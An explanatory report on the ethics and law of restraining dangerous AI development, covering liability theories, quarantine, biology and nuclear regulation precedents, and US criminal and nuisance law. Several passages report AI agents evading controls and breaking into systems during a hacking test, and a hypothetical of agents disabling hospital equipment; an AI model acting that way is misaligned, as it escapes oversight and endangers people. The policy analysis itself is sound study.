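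Scanlon cites the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's point that a person's character shows both in what he ultimately wants and in what he is prepared to accept to get it. This helps in judging how much less blame a reckless developer deserves than an attacker. The attacker is plainly worse in what he wants, but the two may be closer in what they will accept, for example if the developer puts the odds of human extinction at 10% and carries on for the money.

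If a developer is careful and has good reason to think its work is valuable and the risk is tiny, it isn't at fault and shouldn't be punished even if things go wrong. An employee's blame depends on what they knew and did. An engineer who reasonably trusts the company's safety tests is much less to blame than a manager who hides a bad result.

### Who may be harmed to stop a threat?

Philosophers have worked out the ethics of prevention mostly through cases of lethal self-defence. The cases are odd, but much of the reasoning also applies to milder harms, such as closing a laboratory.

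Thomson begins with a driver who hates you and tries to run you down in his truck. She thinks you may blow up the truck with your anti-tank gun if nothing less will stop him. In her second case, a villain has drugged the driver into temporary madness, so he is blameless, but she thinks you may still fire. In her third, somebody pushes a fat man off a cliff above you, and he will crush you unless you tilt your awning and send him to his death on the road below. She thinks you may tilt it, although he isn't doing anything. In her view, all three will violate your right not to be killed unless you stop them, so they have no right that you not kill them. A bystander keeps that right, so you may not kill him to save yourself.

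McMahan (2018) objects that a falling man can no more violate a right than a falling boulder can. He holds that someone who isn't responsible for the threat he poses keeps the same protection as a bystander. On this view, a person is liable if he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, even if he isn't at fault. McMahan's main example is a driver who maintains his car and drives with care, but loses control in a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. If one of them must die, McMahan thinks it is fairer that the driver does, because he chose to drive knowing that it posed a tiny risk to others. By contrast, a man who makes a call on a phone that a villain has secretly wired to a bomb isn't liable, because he couldn't have foreseen any risk in making a call.

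Jonathan Quong disagrees about the driver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes his view that careful driving is a practice whose benefits justify its risks, so people have no right to have others refrain from it. He thinks a person becomes liable by treating others as if they lacked rights they actually have. Helen Frowe criticises his claim about driving and also raises a problem for Thomson. If someone who maliciously blocks your escape from a fire is liable, and fault makes no difference to liability, then someone who blocks it innocently must be liable too, which Thomson denies.

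Suppose a developer's next system will kill a great many people unless someone stops the project. The table applies each account, and the stricter view that only the blameworthy are liable, to the people involved.

| Account | Reckless developer | Careful developer | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the blameworthy are liable | Liable | Not liable | Liable only if personally at fault |
| Thomson | Others may stop it | Others may stop it just the same | Protected if he is in effect a bystander |
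| McMahan | Liable, and to more harm because of its fault | Liable, but to less | Liable according to his share of responsibility |
| Quong | Liable | Not liable if careful AI development is a justified practice, like driving | Probably not liable if he reasonably trusts the safety tests |

On all four accounts, others may stop the reckless developer, so intent is not a condition of prevention. Quong goes further than most and holds that how much defensive harm a person is liable to depends on the importance of the right he threatens, not on how culpable he is. On that view, a lack of malice would not by itself entitle a reckless developer to gentler treatment.

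The accounts disagree mainly about the careful developer. It resembles McMahan's driver more than the man with the phone, because AI companies have publicly warned of the dangers of their own work. Quong's comparison with driving may protect it, but only if AI development as a whole is justified, which is the question in dispute. The philosopher David Clark has also objected that Quong's account lets off people who are mistaken about danger rather than about rights. This objection seems especially strong here, because a developer that wrongly concluded its model was safe would have been mistaken about danger.

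Employees rarely pose a threat directly, but people can be liable for harms they contribute to from a distance. In a case based on Frowe's work, one person makes arrows, another dips them in poison, and a third shoots them at a victim. It would be strange if the victim could defend herself only against the archer. McMahan similarly argues that an official whose specious legal arguments make it possible to torture suspects is liable, even though he never touches anyone. An employee who knowingly writes a misleading safety report would be in a similar position.

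An employee whose work makes no difference might still be liable as an accomplice. Saba Bazargan discusses a lookout who falls asleep during a bank robbery. The robbery would have gone ahead without him, but he seems a legitimate target if stopping him is the only way to save a witness from the gang, because he joined a common criminal project. Most AI workers have joined a project to build a useful product, so they can be accomplices in this sense only if that project is itself wrong and they are in a position to know it. Several writers also think that contributions as small as those of most civilians to an unjust war don't make anyone liable to be killed.

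These accounts assume that the threat is real. Thomson expressly leaves open what people may do when harm is only probable, and most of the literature concerns what is permissible given the actual facts. A government deciding about AI can only estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It can use these accounts to work out whom it would wrong by acting, but not how likely the catastrophe must be to justify acting.

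### Coercion without blame

Governments already restrain people who have done nothing wrong when they impose quarantines. A traveller who sat beside a patient with a deadly infection may have to stay indoors for weeks, even though he probably isn't infected. Officials confine him because he would put others in grave danger if he were infected, and they can't yet tell whether he is.

Confining the traveller is justified as the lesser evil, and that justification brings duties that punishment doesn't. Because he hasn't forfeited any rights, the harm prevented must be much greater than the harm done to him, and officials must choose the least restrictive measure that will work. If daily testing would be enough, they may not lock him up. They should also release him once the danger has passed and compensate him for his losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-defence explains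 that people harmed as the lesser evil generally have a claim to compensation, while a culpable attacker has none. That claim doesn't always include a right to resist. For example, a family whose house must be demolished for a new road can demand payment but may not fight off the demolition crew.

A government could treat a careful AI developer in the same way. It could order a halt to a training run without accusing anyone of a crime, limit the order to the dangerous part of the work, and lift it when the developer showed that the system was safe. If sealing off the tests were enough, the government would not be justified in closing the company.

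The comparison with quarantine is weaker on compensation. A quarantined traveller didn't choose his exposure and made no money from it, whereas a developer chose to build the system and hopes to profit. McMahan's treatment of the conscientious driver suggests a middle course. Because the driver isn't at fault, McMahan thinks the pedestrian might have to accept a minor injury rather than kill him, if they could share the harm. By the same reasoning, the public might bear part of the cost of stopping a careful developer. A reckless developer would have a weak claim to any compensation. The two also differ in duration. Quarantine ends when the incubation period does, but a halt to AI development has no natural end, so a government would have to specify in advance what evidence would end it.

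### Intent as a prediction

Scanlon grants that intentions can indirectly affect what is permissible. One way, which Lillehammer describes as "predictive significance", is that a person's intention affects the likely consequences of his act. This is probably the best reason to treat attackers and careless developers differently, and it can be quantified.

If an attacker has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and never gives up, the chance that he succeeds at least once in ten years is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a careless developer starts at the same 10% but learns from its mistakes, so that its risk halves every year to 5%, 2.5% and so on, its ten-year risk is about 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …). After twenty years, the attacker's total risk reaches 88%, while the developer's is still about 19%.

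The developer has to be able to learn, though. If competition keeps it from slowing down and its yearly risk stays at 10%, its ten-year total is 65%, the same as the attacker's. If the risk instead grew by a fifth each year because capabilities improved faster than safeguards, the total would be about 96%.

| Actor | Risk in year 1 | Change each year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who never stops | 10% | None | 65% |
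| Careless developer that learns | 10% | Halves | 19% |
| Careless developer locked in a race | 10% | None | 65% |
| Careless developer whose systems outgrow its safeguards | 10% | Grows by a fifth | 96% |

These rates are invented, but they show which facts a government needs. Intent is a rough proxy for persistence, so a government that can observe persistence directly should do that instead. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's new monitoring looks like learning, while Anthropic's quickening pace looks more like a race. Companies can also learn only from mistakes that people survive, such as a test agent escaping, and not from an extinction. More than half of the learner's 19% falls in the first year, before it has learned anything.

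Intent also predicts how a threat responds to defences. In Thomson's example, a driver who means to hit you turns the truck when you turn. A careless driver doesn't follow you, so a kerb or a crash barrier protects you better from carelessness than from malice. This difference is less reassuring with advanced AI, because a system may behave like a determined opponent even when the people who build it mean no harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face kept finding ways around controls, although no human wanted them to.

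### When every developer acts reasonably

Any theory that starts from individual fault has trouble with structural risk. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Each can plausibly say that its own risk is small and its work valuable, but together they create a yearly risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, about as much as the single attacker in the table. If one conscientious developer withdraws, the total falls only to 8.6%, even if no rival takes over its customers and staff.

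Developers remain responsible for what they do even if, as they often conclude, stopping alone would be pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who holds his victim down in a bathtub and pays 110 helpers to pour in a litre of water each. A hundred litres are enough to drown her, so no single helper makes a difference. It still seems permissible for her to kill one of them if she must do so to escape.

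The helpers are knowingly taking part in a murder, and AI developers are not. A firing squad is a slightly closer analogy. Five riflemen are about to shoot a prisoner unjustly, only one rifle is loaded, and nobody knows which. If the prisoner could escape by attacking any one of them, it would be odd to require him to find the loaded rifle first. Likewise, if one of ten laboratories is going to cause a disaster and nobody can tell which, a government can't reasonably wait to find out before it restrains them. But the riflemen are all willing to kill, so the analogy can't show that reasonable developers are liable to anything as severe as being attacked.

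Scanlon's general approach to ethics handles the problem better because it tests whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle as a guide to everyone's conduct. A principle that allowed one developer to run a 1% risk would allow the other nine to do so too. People who would have to live with the combined risk of 9.6% have a strong reason to reject it, even if they could have accepted 1%. A fair rule would limit the total risk and share out the burden of reducing it. McMahan thinks the most responsible person should bear the whole burden of averting a threat when it can't be divided, but an industry-wide limit does divide it.

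A developer that keeps building because its rivals do may have a partial excuse. If it then lobbies against a limit that would also bind those rivals, it loses most of that excuse, because it is helping to maintain the race it blames for its conduct.

### Why none of this permits private violence

Even if force may be used against a reckless developer, none of the accounts supports the conclusion that a frightened citizen may attack a researcher or burn down a data centre.

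Defensive force has to be necessary. Thomson says that even the murderous driver must be spared if a shouted warning would stop him. A citizen who fears AI can publish evidence, sue, organise, strike, protest and vote. Even if these methods are too slow, force must also have a real prospect of averting the threat, and an attack on one person or building would leave every other developer, the published research and the funding in place. On Frowe's account, people aren't liable to harm that can't avert the threat they pose. The attack could easily make matters worse by discrediting peaceful critics and giving companies a reason to hide their work.

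Some philosophers defend fighting back with no hope of success. Their usual example is a man trapped in his shelter and surrounded by killers, with no help coming, who shoots one or two of them before he dies. They argue that he is defending his honour or protesting against the wrong. Nobody in the AI dispute is in that position. A violent activist would mostly be attacking employees, whose liability is doubtful on nearly every account above. A fire or a bomb would also endanger bystanders such as cleaners, guards and neighbours.

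The last obstacle is authority. Thomson questions what right a private person has to punish, and the same doubt applies to preventive force when the danger is so uncertain that even experts disagree widely about the odds. If each person could use violence based on his own estimate, someone convinced that AI would soon cure his daughter's illness could claim the same right to use it against people trying to slow AI down. An activist who says he is defending humanity also acts for billions of people who never asked him to, and several philosophers hold that a defender may not act for people who validly refuse his help.

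A legitimate government is better placed on each of these points. It can examine the evidence in public, restrain every developer within its borders at once, correct its mistakes, and compensate the people it wrongly stopped. Its authority is far less clear when the dangerous project is in another country.

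## How have governments treated accidents and attacks in biology and nuclear energy?

Governments have spent decades controlling biology and nuclear technology, both of which could kill very large numbers of people, and in each field they wrote separate rules for accidents and deliberate harm. In biology, as Wolinetz (2024) told a US Senate committee, biosafety means protecting people from pathogens, and biosecurity means keeping pathogens from people who might misuse them. Nuclear officials distinguish safety, which means preventing accidents, from safeguards, which check that a country isn't diverting civilian material to bombs. The separation has worked less well in biology, because a well-meaning scientist can create the same organism that a terrorist would want.

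### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office. In Article I, which NTI reproduces, states promise never to hold biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The drafters had good reason to define the ban by purpose rather than by a list of banned germs. A list would have needed an exemption for every vaccine laboratory and would have gone out of date as soon as somebody engineered a new organism. Article I covers any agent, whatever its origin, so it applies to organisms nobody had imagined in 1972.

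The drawback is that an inspector can't see purpose. A tank for growing bacteria looks much the same in a vaccine plant and a weapons plant. Quantity is a poor guide too, because a state can keep a few vials and grow more when it wants to. The treaty also bans weapons and equipment designed for hostile use, but ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* points out that few items could be used only for that purpose.

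Defensive research makes violations of the Biological Weapons Convention harder to identify. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that US agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant that could produce germs using commercially available equipment. Officials said they were studying what an enemy might do. Some arms-control experts thought the bomblet broke the treaty, and an outsider could not have settled the question by examining the device.

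The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection protocol until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022 with allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

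### The Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a vast scale. It ran much of its weapons programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it.

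Soviet authorities blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this explanation plausible. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson's team went to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that the plant might have released less than a gram of spores.

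Nobody intended these deaths, although the Soviet government did intend to make weapons. The treaty restricted the purpose of the work and did nothing to make the plant safe. Secrecy kept outside safety inspectors away, and the need to hide a treaty violation gave officials a reason to mislead the doctors treating the patients. A badly enforced ban on AI development could do similar damage by driving projects into places where nobody reports accidents. But Sverdlovsk is weak evidence against bans, because a military germ programme would probably have been secret even without the treaty, and a ban with no inspectors was not a serious test of enforcement.

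The United States had the reverse experience in 2001, when somebody posted anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The treaty's test did not guard against him because his employer's purpose was lawful. Congress had already responded to the letters by tightening the rules for dangerous pathogens and toxins listed as select agents. Laboratories that hold them must register, submit their staff to security checks, and report any theft, loss or release, so the rules cover both deliberate misuse and accidents.

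### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In 2011 two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, created versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations might signal a human pandemic. Critics feared that the virus would leak or that someone would copy the methods, but nobody thought the scientists were terrorists, so they would have passed a test based on their purpose.

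American officials first tried a list of 15 pathogens. A September 2014 policy required federally funded scientists who worked with any of them to alert their institutions to potentially dangerous experiments, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. Federal laboratories had had a series of accidents that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of government workers to live anthrax. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

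The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department replaced it with case-by-case review of the riskiest proposals. Klotz and Koblentz, two scientists who advise an arms-control group, called the review's principles reasonable but thought the process could be stronger. Only a handful of projects were reviewed in the first few years, largely because funding officials decided which ones to refer and the definition of qualifying projects was narrow.

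In 2024 the Biden administration replaced the short list with broad categories, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). The new rules were due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace them and suspended federal funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime. His officials missed their own deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

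The U.S. government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and that could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread or resist a vaccine, and reviving an extinct agent.

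This wording treats an experimenter who tries to make a virus more contagious the same as one who does so unexpectedly. It resembles the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, except that the scientist need not have been aware of the risk. A researcher who merely fails to recognise and report that an experiment has come within the wording can lose current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Anyone whose work may have come within it must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. By comparison, OpenAI waited until the following month to tell the Australian government about its Medicare breach.

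The ban therefore applies regardless of intent to do harm, but the penalties are mostly financial. The policy also has large gaps. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and a complete ban would need a new law. AI is likely to matter most in purely computational biology, but the policy permits this work, including the design of novel organisms by software, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

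The ban was due to take effect only in mid-November 2026, so it is too early to say how well it works. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban's flexible treatment of borderline cases because no list can anticipate everything biologists will do. But this flexibility makes the rules vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The main American society of microbiologists warns that the ban will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News for *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the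 government should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

### Mirror life

The nearest biological precedent for a ban on superintelligence concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $3 million to researchers who hoped to build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Some of those researchers later joined a group of 38 scientists who concluded that nobody should build mirror cells.

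In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain why mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and they would probably miss many mirror-image molecules. Viruses that prey on bacteria couldn't infect a mirror bacterium, and many other predators might be unable to digest it. It could still feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, which are common in nature and inside the body. The group could not rule out a worst case in which a mirror bacterium spreads through many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

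Adamala and colleagues recommend forbidding any research whose goal is a mirror bacterium, even a contained one. They argue that a bacterium engineered to depend on a nutrient not found in nature might evolve out of that dependence, and that once it existed, somebody else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. They would also ban making certain precursors, such as a full mirror genome, and would consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. Research on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs, would continue without new restrictions.

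Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) treat carelessness and malice alike in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They argue that policymakers must consider every actor who might build a mirror organism, not only adversaries, because it could be impossible to contain after the first successful experiment. They put cooperation first, and want the United States to work openly with China, avoid provoking a race, and renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it. Their second line of effort targets scientists at home and abroad, with steps to make the work less attractive and with monitoring, verification and other "early-stage deterrence tools".

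The campaign against mirror bacteria has gone well so far. A German government advisory committee supported the key findings of the scientists' analysis, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). An American and a Chinese arms-control organisation have jointly declared that nobody should create mirror bacteria, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), and the new American funding ban covers them. But hardly anyone has had to give up much. In 2024, mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, no company earned money from them, and the scientists thought other methods could supply most of the benefits. The campaign's success is good evidence that researchers will renounce a dangerous goal when they lose little by doing so, but it is little evidence of what they would do if they had more to lose.

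### Nuclear safeguards and nuclear safety

Governments have kept the two sets of rules further apart in nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers, and check footage from cameras they have installed. Their central unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody might make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

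The standard safeguards agreement covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". If a government can't account for 8 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors can report it without proving what the government wanted the plutonium for. The case can then go to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a mixed record of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret bomb programme during the years they were checking its declared material. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites, but states can choose whether to sign it. In North Korea, inspectors detected a problem in 1992, when their samples contradicted the government's account of its plutonium, but enforcement failed and the country tested a bomb in 2006.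 Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 or more that President Kennedy feared there would be by the 1970s. Safeguards are part of the reason, as are alliances that reduced countries' need for their own bombs.

The rules for preventing reactor accidents are less intrusive. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, each member writes a report on its civilian power plants every three years and answers questions from the others. Members promise to improve unsafe plants or close them as soon as practical, but they may consider their energy needs when deciding how soon. The convention has no inspectors or penalties.

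On 26 April 1986, operators at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl nuclear plant lost control of a reactor during a safety test, after disabling several protective systems. The Soviet government said nothing in public until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments responded with a treaty that requires prompt warning of any accident that could affect other countries. Plant operators around the world set up an association in 1989 to inspect one another's plants, and Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same design.

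A Soviet court sentenced the director of the Chernobyl plant and two of its senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp, but the trial missed much of the cause of the disaster. In 1992 an IAEA advisory group revised its earlier account and put much more of the blame on the reactor's design, whose dangers Soviet specialists knew about but had not properly explained to the operators.

No international body gained the power to close a reactor after Chernobyl. The plant's three surviving units went back into service, and the last ran until 2000. Japan had been a member of the Convention on Nuclear Safety for about 15 years when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011, and throughout that time its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment with stricter design rules. The United States and Russia were among the members that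 opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

Safety rules can be very coercive where someone has the authority to enforce them. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for two years. The European Union made Lithuania close two Chernobyl-type reactors as a condition of membership. States have sanctioned countries over suspected nuclear weapons programmes and bombed some of the sites, but they have never sanctioned or bombed a country just because its reactors were unsafe.

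| Rule | What triggers it | Coercion | Must someone intend harm? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Agents with no peaceful justification | Complaint to the Security Council | Yes, in effect | The Soviet Union cheated for years |
| US funding ban of 2026 | A dangerous result that research seeks, achieves or substantially risks | Loss of funding for up to five years | No | Too new to judge |
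| Proposed mirror-life rules | The goal of building the organism, or key parts of it | A US funding ban so far | No | Nobody has built one |
| IAEA safeguards | Missing or undeclared nuclear material | Inspections, then possible sanctions | No, though suspicion matters | Few new nuclear powers, some serious evasions |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Running a civilian power plant | Questions from other members | No | More openness, but it didn't prevent Fukushima |

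### Restricting the object instead of the purpose

When regulators can't tell what something is for by inspecting it, they have often restricted the thing itself, the amount of it, or the activity that produces it. The clearest example is the treatment of peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear blasts to dig canals and free natural gas, and the two countries eventually set off about 150 for civilian purposes. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised that a nuclear device for digging a harbour could also be used as a bomb, so they banned non-nuclear members from acquiring any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. In return, they promised those members a share of any peaceful benefits from explosions that the nuclear powers would carry out.

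India, which never joined the treaty, confirmed their fears in 1974 when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main exporters responded by coordinating controls on their sales. Iran also insisted that its nuclear programme was peaceful, which other governments doubted. The 2015 nuclear deal capped the purity of Iran's uranium at 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and its stockpile at 300 kilograms. Inspectors could verify both limits without judging Iran's motives, and they repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying until after the United States withdrew in 2018.

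Rules of this kind deliberately restrict innocent people too. A country couldn't use a nuclear explosive to dig a canal, even if its only aim was to build a canal. In exchange, regulators get a test they can apply before any harm occurs, without having to accuse the country of a crime.

Some of these rules do depend on intent, but it is the intent to make the dangerous thing. The American policy covers research that "seeks" a deadlier pathogen, and the mirror-life proposal covers anyone whose goal is a mirror bacterium, even if they hope to cure disease with it. This intent would be easy to prove in AI, because several leading companies openly say they aim to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks.

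### How well the analogy fits AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to AI with a draft treaty that limits the computing used in training. The chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading developer needs thousands of them, so in this respect they resemble enriched uranium. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as in 1970, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms steadily increase what developers can get from the same computing. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the limit to stop it from becoming looser every year.

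AI also has no counterpart to a list of pathogens. Biologists could identify anthrax as dangerous before a lab handled it, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and Anthropic's pre-release checks missed the behaviour behind its worst intrusion. American biology policy has moved away from lists towards judging work by its likely consequences. That approach is more promising for AI, though the complaints about vagueness would apply there too. Biologists also have decades of experience in guessing which mutations make a virus worse, and AI developers lack comparable experience in predicting what a model will be able to do.

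Funding rules would also have much less force in AI. Pathogen research depends heavily on public grants, so a government can stop much of it by refusing to fund it. Frontier AI companies raise their money from private investors, so a government would have to pass and enforce a law to stop them. That law would also restrict something many people already use. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that ordinary uses such as coding assistants and customer service need only familiar tools like audits and liability, and that only extreme applications call for something closer to nuclear controls. The proposed mirror-life rules make a similar distinction by not restricting useful molecules. This distinction is harder to make in AI because the same general model may be used both to answer customers' questions and to break into computers.

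Makrehchi also observes that AI models spread cheaply once their developers release them, whereas a bomb-maker needs rare materials. A model is in this way more like a mirror bacterium than plutonium, and a rule that took effect only after release would come too late. Nuclear-style peer review would be hard to apply to AI for a different reason. Power companies lose little by sharing safety lessons because most of them don't compete for the same customers, and an accident at one plant damages the reputation of all the others. AI developers also share a reputation, but they are racing each other, and a detailed account of what went wrong may help a rival build a better system.

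AI differs most deeply from nuclear energy and biology in how it can become dangerous. A reactor is dangerous when it malfunctions and a laboratory virus when it escapes, so engineers can aim to prevent those failures. Developers build AI agents to act in the outside world, and an agent that is very good at pursuing goals could be dangerous because it works as designed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using the skill the test was meant to measure. Gain-of-function research is the closest parallel, since the scientist makes a virus more dangerous on purpose. But the scientist plans to keep the virus in a sealed laboratory permanently, while an AI company that succeeds plans to sell the result to as many customers as it can.

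## Can building dangerous AI be punished as a crime?

American prosecutors would struggle to convict an AI company for building a dangerous system that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The closest existing crimes carry light penalties and fit a person waving a gun much better than a company training a model. Congress has more room to act. It has already made it a crime, punishable by prison, to make an atomic weapon or the smallpox virus, even without meaning to use it. In September 2026, two lawmakers proposed treating superintelligence in much the same way. Defining what their bill forbids is harder than justifying punishment without intent.

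### Reckless endangerment

Under the Model Penal Code, it is a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury. The offence doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge commits it even if he misses every car. David Krueger, a researcher who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argued in 2026 that prosecutors could win such a case against an AI developer under existing law.

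Parts of the case would be easy to prove. The prosecutor must show that the developer was aware of the risk, and frontier developers have described it in public. Under the Code, a company is guilty if its board or a senior manager authorised the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. Frontier training runs cost so much that senior people have to approve them.

The danger itself is much harder to prove, which is what lawyers mean when they call the harm speculative. A Pennsylvania court held in 1978 that a man who pointed an unloaded air gun at police officers had not committed reckless endangerment, because the law requires real danger and not just the fear of it. Defence lawyers for an AI company would argue that its model, like the unloaded gun, poses no real danger. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had created a substantial risk of catastrophe, though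 not that a catastrophe was likely. The defence could call distinguished experts who put the risk near zero.

Lawyers also doubt that prosecutors could prove causation. Reckless endangerment doesn't require an injury, so a prosecutor doesn't have to trace a death to the company, but must still connect the danger to something the company did. Much of the feared harm depends on later events, such as a thief stealing the model or a rival copying its methods. A company might also argue that the danger would exist without it because its competitors are building the same thing. That argument should fail, just as a drunk driver can't excuse himself by pointing to other drunk drivers, but it could still confuse a jury.

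The prosecutor must also show that the risk was unjustifiable. In its defense, the company could cite President Donald Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A speech doesn't make reckless conduct lawful, but jurors may hesitate to convict a company for pursuing something the president has publicly urged it to build.

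Even a successful prosecution might achieve little. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has no general crime of reckless endangerment. New York does, but a prosecutor there would have to argue that work done in California endangered New Yorkers. The ordinary New York offence carries less than a year in jail. The maximum rises to seven years if the defendant created a grave risk of death and showed "depraved indifference to human life", which would be very hard to prove about a company with a large safety department.

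Krueger's argument is most plausible for a narrow charge. Suppose a company's staff warn that the AI agents in a hacking test can reach the internet, a manager restarts the test with the monitoring off, and the agents disable equipment in an intensive care unit. A prosecutor could bring that case even if every patient survived, because the danger was concrete and the manager had been warned. But a conviction would punish a badly run test, and the company could go on building more capable models.

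### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the right to clean water or safe streets. As a crime, it is usually minor (a misdemeanour in California). Nuisance law has more force in civil court, where a state can ask a judge to order the defendant to stop.

Judges have occasionally ordered a dangerous activity to stop before anyone was hurt. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that made a company close a chemical-waste landfill in the village of Wilsonville and dig up the waste. The site had its permits and hadn't poisoned anybody. But it sat above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground could sink and that the chemicals could leak or explode. The majority found that harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the majority's test too strict. In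 his view, a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe.

Ryan's approach would suit AI, where the probability is disputed and the possible harm is enormous. But it appeared only in a concurring opinion, and courts generally want strong evidence that harm is coming before they shut down a lawful business. Courts also disagree about whether nuisance law applies to products. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that nuisance law didn't extend to making and selling a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive, and made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to remove it from old houses because they had promoted it for home use while knowing it was dangerous. But lead paint had already been poisoning children for decades, while a state suing over superintelligence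 would be asking a judge to act on a forecast of harm.

The moral advantage of a nuisance order over a prosecution is that a judge can halt a dangerous activity without condemning anyone, much as officials can quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong. A court might sensibly order a company to disconnect a test from the internet. But it would be poorly suited to deciding how capable the country's AI systems should be allowed to become, because a judge hears one case at a time and has no technical staff.

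### What prosecutors can do after someone is hurt

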